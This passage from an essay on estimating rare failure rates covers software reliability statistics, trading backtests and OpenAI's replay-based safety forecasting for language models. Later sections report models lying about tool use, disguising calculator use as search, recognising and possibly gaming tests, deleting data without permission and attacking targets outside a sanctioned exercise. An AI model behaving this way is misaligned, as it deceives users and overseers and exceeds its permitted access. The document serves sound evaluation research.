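Lorenzo Strigini co-wrote both the 1993 argument and the vehicle study. The two papers are consistent, but the earlier one raises an awkward question about what the 90% in the later one is based on.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using historical evidence, such as the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence in the next system. But for a whole vehicle, success means a fatality rate that really was 100 times lower than a human driver's, and confirming that for one earlier vehicle by the 3/p rule would take about 27 billion miles of driving. A track record for whole vehicles would therefore be harder to obtain than the direct test evidence it is meant to replace.

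High confidence is easier to justify for a small safety subsystem with one simple task, such as stopping the vehicle. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and it may have many comparable predecessors. Zhao and colleagues had this kind of design in mind. For the broker, the equivalent would be a short piece of code that blocks any purchase above the client's order. Believing that the developers are good at their jobs would not justify 90% confidence.

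The amount of testing required also depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence, which nobody can measure precisely. In the vehicle example, an assessor with 80% prior confidence needs 144 million miles, and one with 90% needs 69 million. An assessor with 95% needs none, because they already have the confidence that the test was supposed to provide. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend using formal methods to question experts and checking how the conclusion changes across every reasonably defensible prior. If those priors range from 80% to 95%, the check will show that the conclusion depends mainly on which one is chosen.

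A firm that releases a version every week can also use the previous version as a source of prior evidence. To do so, it needs an argument about what has changed and a different form of CBI.

### Tests that are not independent

Both the 3/p rule and the calculations above assume that tests are independent, which is often doubtful. The broker's 30,000 live orders come from 15 weeks, or 75 trading days. If the exchange's condition on the day decides whether the duplicate-order fault appears, the broker has closer to 75 tests, and can claim only that the fault appears on fewer than about 4% of days.

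Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how much such doubts matter. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd x and the probability λ that one failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters and so do successes. The probability of n successes in a row is

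(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

When λ is 1, the second factor is 1 and the expression reduces to 1 − x. A system with a pfd slightly worse than 1 in 10,000 can then pass every test with a probability of almost 0.9999, however many tests are run.

An assessor may think dependence between test outcomes is unlikely without being able to exclude it. Salako and Zhao gave a 5% prior probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate. The doubt about negative dependence had no noticeable effect, but the doubt about positive dependence meant that, as failure-free tests accumulated, the conservative confidence first rose, much as it would with independent tests, then peaked and fell towards zero.

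A very long run of tests without a failure may mean that the system is excellent, or that the tests were never going to catch it failing, perhaps because they were too easy or the oracle was faulty. Tests that cannot catch failures produce a perfect record at any length, so under the most pessimistic prior, confidence in the system eventually falls to zero as the record grows. I would not expect a sensible assessor to lose all faith in a program because it had worked for too long, but the result does show that the ten-millionth test of the same kind may add no assurance.

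In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that a test record with no failures sometimes gives less confidence than one with some failures. Presumably a few scattered failures help because they show that the tests can detect failures and that the failures don't cluster. The broker can get the same reassurance more easily by planting known faults in a copy of the algorithm and checking that the tests find them. It can also spread its tests over many days and conditions.

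### Records that leave out the type of failure

A log may record that something failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that either allows an autonomous vehicle's next move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous move. They compared an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only the total number of failures.

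An assessor who knows the type of any failure and one who has only a coarse log need exactly the same amount of evidence while there are no failures, but their requirements differ greatly after one failure. In one example, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before the failure. The assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10 trillion more to restore 95% confidence, while the assessor with the coarse log calculated a number about 1,000 times smaller.

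No amount of further success was enough under a weaker assumption, in which the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two errors. If that error occurs, the pessimistic conclusion is that this monitor was not a good one, and later successes cannot undo that conclusion. The number of successes required becomes finite again if the assessor has grounds to believe that even the best monitors occasionally make each kind of error.

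So an assessor can apply a conservative method to vague records and get an optimistic answer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad make the more general point that CBI is conservative only relative to a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model. A prior that is the worst case for "the pfd is below 1 in 10,000" may not be the worst case for "there will be no failure in the next 2,000 orders", which is the kind of claim firms use when deciding how far to extend a rollout. When the types of failure are unknown, they advise calculating the confidence for every possible breakdown and using the lowest, although it is easier to record each failure's type when it happens.

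### Critics of software failure statistics

Some engineers think the whole approach is a mistake. Daniels and Tudor accept that a program either succeeds or fails on each run, but deny that it usually has the same probability of success each time. They give the example of a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times, then fails when the counter returns to zero. Just before that failure, the 3/p rule would have given 95% confidence in a pfd below about 1 in 22,000. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run without failure for four years, some 35,000 hours, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

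Both programs pass because every test comes from the same period of the program's operation, so these examples are good evidence against that particular way of collecting evidence. If testers set the date and the counter at random across the values that will occur in use, leap days will turn up about once in 1,461 tests. The critics reply that testers must first know that the date and the counter matter, and that real programs depend on their surroundings in ways that are hard to list. I think that is right, and it is a reason to distrust any very small pfd that rests on service history alone. Daniels and Tudor themselves allow that the statistics may be valid for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

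They propose instead writing better requirements and using formal methods, which verify software by mathematical analysis. The aviation standard DO-178C likewise does not assign failure rates to software. They report that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to this standard, or its predecessor, failed to implement its requirements. The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements were dangerous.

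This is an impressive record, though citing it is itself an argument from operating history. The record also comes from an industry that changes its software slowly. A firm that rewrites its algorithm weekly can use the same methods, but it cannot cite the record as evidence for its own software. Daniels and Tudor still conclude, as Littlewood and Strigini had argued, that statistical models cannot in general demonstrate the lowest failure rates.

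### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Waiting for rare events is wasteful if the tester already has some idea of what causes them. Importance sampling exploits this. The tester draws cases from a distribution R that contains more of the dangerous ones than the operational profile Q does, and then corrects for having done so. If x₁ to xₙ are the test cases, the estimate is

pfd ≈ (1/n) × the sum of Q(xᵢ)/R(xᵢ) over the cases that fail.

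A slow exchange triggers the duplicate-order fault, which affects one parent order in 100,000 in quiet markets. With ordinary sampling, the broker would need 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If it instead simulates a long delay on half of its test orders, it needs only 1,000 tests to see about 500 failures. Long delays are 50,000 times more common in the test than in reality, so the broker weights each failure by 1/50,000. The estimated pfd is then (500/1,000) × (1/50,000), or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

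The saving depends on the broker already knowing how common long delays are and which conditions cause faults. If long delays are ten times more common than it believes, its estimate will be ten times too low. If another fault appears only when a company splits its shares, a test full of exchange delays will probably miss it. Importance sampling is therefore an efficient way to measure known dangers, but it may not help to find unknown ones. Salako and Muhammad mention its use in testing autonomous vehicles on rare, safety-critical scenarios, and note that methods of this kind typically need detailed data or validated simulation models.

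### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach tries to estimate events rarer than any in the sample. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. Researchers who know the right shape can use the largest values in a small sample to estimate the maximum of a much larger one.

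The method needs a graded measure of how close each case came to failing, because a record of passes and failures doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from a safe one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a measure for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary at random, so it may refuse a query once and give a harmful answer the next time. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred.

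The forecast has four steps.

1. Take a sample of m queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each. This can mean asking many times and counting. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, the tester can calculate its probability from the model directly, which is much cheaper.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. If the tail has the shape known as a Gumbel distribution, the points lie close to a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction above ψ. Fit a and b by least squares.
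4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. This is the score to expect from the worst of n queries, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a score of −2.0 at the top 1% and −1.5 at the top 0.1%. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
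|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | extrapolated |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | extrapolated |

The forecast can also give the chance of at least one bad answer across all the queries. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%.

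Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each substance, then compared forecasts from small samples with the full sets. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Under the 3/p rule, 900 tests without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 300, which still allows for hundreds of failures in 90,000 queries.

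Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Many of those must have been forecasts of tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

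A safety team would care most about that 34%. The forecast is a best estimate without a confidence bound, whereas the 3/p rule gives only a bound. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They also note that a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries are sampled.

The method assumes that test queries and queries in real use come from the same distribution, though their number may differ. This assumption will often be false to some degree, because people who want to misuse a model will change their queries when the old ones fail, and ordinary users will find new uses for it. Later work has tried to relax it. The extrapolation was also fairly short, at most three orders of magnitude. A popular model handles billions of queries a day, and the researchers expect the trend to hold at that scale but had no practical way to check. Danielsson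 and Zer's warning about inferring very rare market events from moderately rare ones applies here too.

The broker could try the same thing with a graded measure such as the loss on each order. This might work for losses at the far end of ordinary variation, as when a thin market makes a large order expensive. It would not work for the duplicate-order fault. The client loses nothing extra if the exchange confirms an order in 29 seconds, but ends up buying the shares twice if confirmation takes 31. The losses on a thousand ordinary orders show no sign of this fault, however carefully the broker fits a line to the worst ten. The broker could look for near misses in the delays instead, but only if it already suspected that delays matter.

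## Backtesting: replaying past conditions

A backtest runs a new version on recorded past conditions, and its main advantage is speed. A year of the broker's records contains about 104,000 parent orders, which five computers, each handling one order per second, could replay in six hours. If none of the orders led to extreme behaviour, the 3/p rule would give 95% confidence that the pfd is below about 1 in 35,000, compared with 1 in 670 after a week of live trading. The broker could repeat this for every Monday's release, and no client would lose money if a version failed the test.

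This calculation is generous because it counts each replayed order as a real one, even though the record only shows how the market behaved without the new version trading in it.

Simulations, stress tests and live trials get their conditions differently from backtests. A simulation generates them from a model, so it can include events that never happened and traders who respond to the algorithm, but only the events and responses that the model's builders thought of. A stress test uses conditions chosen for their severity, so it can show what a version does in a crash but not how often crashes occur. A live trial shows how other traders actually react, but it can lose real money. The categories overlap, since a replay of 6 May 2010 is both a backtest and a stress test, and most backtests need some simulation to fill gaps in the record.

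### How a trading backtest works

Suppose the broker wants to try Monday's version on last year's orders.

1. It fixes the version, the period and the limit on harm before seeing any results.
2. It loads the clients' parent orders and every recorded quote and trade, each with the time at which it reached the broker.
3. It steps through the record in order, giving the algorithm only what was known at each moment.
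4. Whenever the algorithm sends a child order, a program decides whether the exchange would have filled it, at what price and after what delay.
5. The broker deducts fees, compares the prices paid with the day's average, and checks every parent order against the limit.

The fourth step is partly guesswork. If the record shows 500 shares on offer at 10.00 and the algorithm orders 300, the program can reasonably fill the order at 10.00. If the algorithm orders 2,000, the program has to assume where the other 1,500 would have come from and what they would have cost.

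A common error is to let the algorithm use information that did not yet exist at the time being replayed. Suppose it spreads its purchases in proportion to the day's total trading volume. The record for any past day includes that total, but nobody knew it at 10 a.m. An algorithm that reads it will time its purchases well in the backtest but cannot do so in live trading. The choice of companies can introduce the same error. If the broker replays only shares that still trade today, it leaves out companies that collapsed, where extreme losses are most likely.

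Retraining makes this error harder to avoid. If the broker replays last year with the price model it refitted at the weekend, the model has already learned from the prices it is supposed to predict. The broker can instead rebuild the model for each past week using only earlier data. That gives a fair estimate of how well weekly retraining works, but it does not test the model due for release on Monday, because there are no data yet from after that model's training period.

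Leaving costs out of a backtest mostly distorts averages. Suppose a new version saves 1.20 per parent order before fees and the old one saves 1.00, but the new version sends 60 child orders per parent order and the old one sends 20. With a fee of 0.01 per child order, the new version saves 0.60 after fees and the old one saves 0.80. Omitting a fee rarely hides a disaster, because the fee is small on every order. It is more dangerous for the broker to treat a cost as constant when it soars in a crisis. For example, a backtest of the afternoon of the Flash Crash that assumed the usual gap between buying and selling prices would leave out most of what made that afternoon dangerous.

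The fault that matters most for extreme behaviour is that a recorded market cannot react to the new orders. A simplified version of the feedback between selling and trading volume in the Flash Crash shows why a replay would miss the danger. Suppose an algorithm sells a fraction a of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells leads other traders to resell k more. If ordinary trading is V₀ contracts a minute, the volume in minute t is

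V(t) = V₀ + (1 + k) × a × V(t − 1).

If a(1 + k) is below 1, volume settles at V₀ / (1 − a(1 + k)). When a is 10% and k is 4, that is twice the ordinary volume, V₀. When a is 10% and k is 9 or more, volume and the algorithm's selling both keep growing. In a backtest, the recorded volume stays at V₀ whatever the algorithm does, so the algorithm sells a steady 10% of V₀ at every value of k.

The distortion hardly matters for small orders. If the algorithm buys 0.1% of the day's volume, other traders would probably have behaved much as they did. But an algorithm that has gone wrong tends to place large orders, so a replay is least accurate in the cases that matter most here. This inaccuracy is a bigger problem for limits on effects than for limits on actions. A replay has to be accurate only up to the forbidden purchase to show that the algorithm would have bought more shares than the client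 ordered, but it also has to be accurate afterwards to show what the purchase would have cost.

Ordinary market data also omit the exchange's replies to the broker, so a replay of prices alone will not reveal the duplicate-order fault. If the broker logged how long each of its orders took to confirm, it can replay those delays too. Finally, a broker that tests many versions of the algorithm on the same record and keeps the best will overestimate how well that version performs.

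### The Basel test of value at risk

A backtest of profit estimates how much an algorithm would have made on average, while a backtest of tail risk counts how often losses exceeded a stated level. The same record may give a good estimate of average profit but a poor one of tail risk. The most established backtest of tail risk comes from banking. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced it in the *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and the current version is in the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

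Each day, a bank's risk model estimates a value at risk, here the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank compares these estimates with its actual results over 250 trading days, about a year. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is an exception, and an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The number of exceptions determines the multiplier on the capital that the bank must hold against trading losses, from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red.

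This test examines a bank's forecasts, not an algorithm's actions, and it uses actual results, so nobody has to guess how an order would have been filled. Banks must still decide which results to count, because fee income can hide a trading loss, and trades made during the day can cause a loss that the model was not designed to predict. The Committee therefore requires two calculations, one with the actual results and one with the results the bank would have had if it had kept its end-of-day positions unchanged. It then uses the larger of the two exception counts.

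Suppose a model's true coverage is 98%, so large losses are twice as common as the model predicts. The probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding the values for zero to four exceptions gives 43.9%. Nearly half of such models therefore land in the green zone. The same calculation gives the other figures.

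| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off both rejects few accurate models and accepts few inaccurate ones, so it uses an intermediate zone where supervisors ask for more information. More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 15 exceptions would reject about 8% of accurate models and accept about 10% of models with 98% coverage. But collecting that much data takes four years, and a firm that changes its model often will not have that many results from one version.

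The test becomes much weaker further into the tail. Suppose a bank tests a loss threshold that its model predicts will be exceeded on one day in 10,000. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the bank would still have about a 78% chance of seeing no exceptions in 250 days. The count of exceptions also doesn't measure how large each loss was. A green result is therefore decent evidence about fairly bad days but very little evidence about ruinous ones.

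### OpenAI's replay of conversations

OpenAI has backtested language models under the name "deployment simulation". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The team removed identifying information and included only conversations from people who allowed their use. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of the models' use.

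To forecast how a new model will behave, the researchers pick user messages at random from the previous model's conversations. They delete everything after each message and have the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the response for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about using a tool. The forecast for each type is the share of responses that show it. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

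The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but only some were made in advance. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay system and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

One comparison was between replay and OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine types of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these types changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not show any change.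 The gap is narrower when small changes are included, with replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

The forecasts were also fairly close in size to the true rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much more accurate and some much less.

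| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while acting as though the calculation had been a search. Replay predicted a large fall in the rate of this behaviour, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

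The team's main hypothesis was that replay would beat the simplest possible forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The data did not support this hypothesis. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the actual outcome, so common types of misbehaviour affect the average most. Replay's gain over the simple forecast on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking made its average worse.

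Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. The researchers explain this partly by a constant bias in the replay system, which matters most when little else changes. The result for large changes is encouraging, but a developer cannot know before release which categories will change that much. Replay also estimated the size of the rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but this result emerged only after the team had seen the outcomes and corrected errors in its analysis, so Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation.

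Replaying old conversations can also reveal new behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search for new misbehaviour would have found it before release using only conversations people had held with GPT-5. The researchers describe this as limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

### Errors from the replay and errors from changed prompts

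A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real operation, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This removes the change in messages, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the replay itself. In symbols,

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old messages / rate on new messages) × (rate on new messages / actual rate),

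where both "rate on" terms come from replays of GPT-5.4. The first ratio measures the effect of changed messages and the second the effect of the artificial environment. The two can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since corrected, between the software they used to generate responses and the software ChatGPT uses.

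Tool use is harder to replay, for much the same reason that market reactions are hard for the broker to replay. An AI agent may search the web, edit files and run programs, and the record has no replies to commands that the old model never gave. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and replies, and read-only access to some network services.

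They tried this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge, also a language model, saw a real continuation and a replayed one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the replay 11.6% of the time. With it, the judge picked the replay 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The researchers had adjusted both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a first attempt may not do as well, and the result covers only one kind of task.

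### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model detects the test. Replay should reduce this problem because the messages come from real people. Williams and colleagues checked this by showing complete GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested or monitored.

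| Share of GPT-5.2 conversations | Real use | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved school assignments or people trying out the model.

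Replay matched real use less closely when OpenAI applied it to a later model and to coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. A mixture of models had produced the original sessions, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay. OpenAI gave more weight to the results from its judge, which misclassified Astra's replays as real sessions 42.6% of the time.

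Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and Sol received 73. Neither received any at the highest level, which covers actions that are part of a wider harmful plan. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but leaving out those tasks does not remove cases where a model suspected a test without mentioning it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows.

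Test awareness was a bigger problem in purpose-built tests than in replay. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Replay also showed a smaller improvement from Sol to Astra. In one purpose-built test, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none, whereas in replay severe flags fell by about half. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the gap is smaller in realistic settings. The tests measure different behaviour, so they do not contradict each other, but the replay figure is probably the better guide to ordinary coding work.

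### Replaying driving logs

Vehicle developers face the same problem whenever a safety system changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that either allows an autonomous vehicle's next move or intervenes. If the monitor allows the move, the log records what followed, and an assessor can usually tell whether allowing it was right. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, and the log does not record what would have happened without it.

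An assessor has to reconstruct that journey from the data recorded before the intervention. Terrosi and colleagues recorded a simulated drive without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor switched on. This shows both outcomes, but only in simulation. Schwall and colleagues started with data from public roads and modelled the path the vehicle would have taken, including how other road users might have responded. Their result therefore depends on the model of those road users.

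Much can depend on the reconstruction, as in an invented log that Salako and Muhammad use as an illustration. In one entry, the vehicle is 23.1 metres from an object and approaching it at 7.5 metres per second. In the next, it is 22.4 metres away and approaching at 7.3 metres per second. In both entries, it would reach the object in about 3.1 seconds, and the monitor intervenes. The reconstruction classes the first intervention as necessary and the second as a false alarm. Other data may justify the distinction, but the outcome on the road cannot confirm it, because the monitor intervened both times.

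Such judgements matter most when failures are rare. In the same illustration, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the reconstruction is wrong about one of the false alarms, correcting it halves the estimated false-alarm rate. Salako and Muhammad's statistical method assumes that the labels are right, so the confidence it produces does not account for labelling errors.

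In trading, conversation and driving, a replay is most reliable until the new version first acts differently. OpenAI limits this problem by stopping after one response. In early experiments, continuing for several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts. The broker could likewise test one child order at a time and return to the recorded market after each. This would avoid guessing at long chains of reactions, but it could miss harm that builds up over hundreds of orders.

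### From past data to future behaviour

Someone who approves a version because it passed a backtest is relying on roughly this argument:

- The replay shows what the version would have done in the recorded conditions.
- The checks would have detected any extreme behaviour.
- The version will meet similar conditions after release.
- The record contains enough of the conditions that could trigger extreme behaviour.
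- Therefore the version is very unlikely to behave extremely.

A developer can test the replay's accuracy by running the current version on its own recent period and comparing the result with what that version really did. OpenAI uses this method to isolate errors in the environment, and the broker could use it every week. It works well for common behaviour. But if a failure has never happened, the real and replayed rates will both be zero, which shows little about whether the replay could reproduce it.

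What a replay detects depends on the checks applied to it. A program can check the broker's limit on purchases just by counting shares. Deception is harder to detect, and OpenAI warns that its checks may stop working if future models reveal less in their written reasoning. A search for new types of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search of about 700,000 real conversations would find any new type that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out only new types of misalignment that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations.

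It seems reasonable to assume that conditions in ordinary chat stay similar over a few months. Even forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44 for the GPT-5 models, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. But misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. New tools may also lead people to make requests that no old conversation contains, and replaying more old conversations would not help with that.

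The greatest weakness of backtesting for extreme behaviour is the size of the record. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, and a replay of 200,000 would miss it 98% of the time. The developer would need to replay about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten of them daily. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the forecasts are already unreliable near that rate. The forecast for extremist content, at 1.3 cases per 100,000, rested on perhaps two or three examples and was too low by a factor of 3.5.

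The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling, which can help when the dangerous conditions are somewhere in the record. Ordinary records can leave those conditions out, as the Astra results show. Astra had no top-level flags in 54,218 replayed tasks, which by the 3/p rule supports a rate below about 1 in 18,000 if the replay and the checks were sound. But the UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these results don't estimate how it would behave in real use, but they do show that a rare situation can produce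 severe behaviour far more often than a sample of everyday tasks would suggest.

The broker's year of 104,000 replayed orders has the same weakness. The orders come from about 250 trading days, perhaps none of which resembled the Flash Crash. Ten years of records would raise the total to about a million orders, but might add only one afternoon like that, recorded in a market where the new version was not trading. If the new version buys too many shares in the replay of that afternoon, and the broker can rule out an error in the replay, the broker has good reason to cancel Monday's release. A safe result would show only how the version handles one crash.

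## Safety tests repeated at every update

A 95% confidence bound applies to one version, tested once on data not used to design it. The broker releases a version every Monday, and its developers may try hundreds of settings before choosing one. They also change the algorithm in response to each test result. All of this weakens the guarantee, even if every test is sound.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

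Suppose the developers backtest 1,000 settings that are all equally good. Each backtest measures the average saving per order with random error, and the developers pick the highest result. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, that result will on average be about 3.2 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.05, the chosen setting would appear to save about 0.16 more per order than it does. A single test would produce an error that large less than once in 1,000 times, so the result looks like strong evidence to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999 tests.

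For N candidates, the expected excess in standard errors is approximately

E(N) = 0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 0.368/N),

where Z⁻¹(q) is the point below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. This gives 1.6 for 10 candidates and 2.5 for 100.

Selection can also favour dangerous versions. If half the candidates resemble Version A and half resemble Version B, most of those like B will have no extreme loss in a year's record, only higher savings, so the developers will almost certainly choose one of these.

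A pass-or-fail safety test has the same problem. Under the 3/p rule, a barely unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers submit 20 such versions to independent tests and release whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proposed a way to check whether a selection process picks good candidates or lucky ones. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the candidate with the best results on one set of data ranks below the median on another. They estimate it as follows.

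1. Make a table of results with a row for each day and a column for each candidate.
2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of days, such as the four quarters of a year.
3. Pick half of the blocks, find the best candidate on them, and look up its rank on the other half.
4. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks. Four blocks allow 6 choices and sixteen allow 12,870.
5. The PBO is the share of choices in which the winner ranked in the lower half.

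Bailey and colleagues measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In one example, the strategies that performed best on half the data had ratios between 1 and 3 on that half, but about 78% of them lost money on the other half, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 74%. When the same test was applied to a real investment strategy, about 3% of the selected versions lost money and the PBO was about 4%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%.

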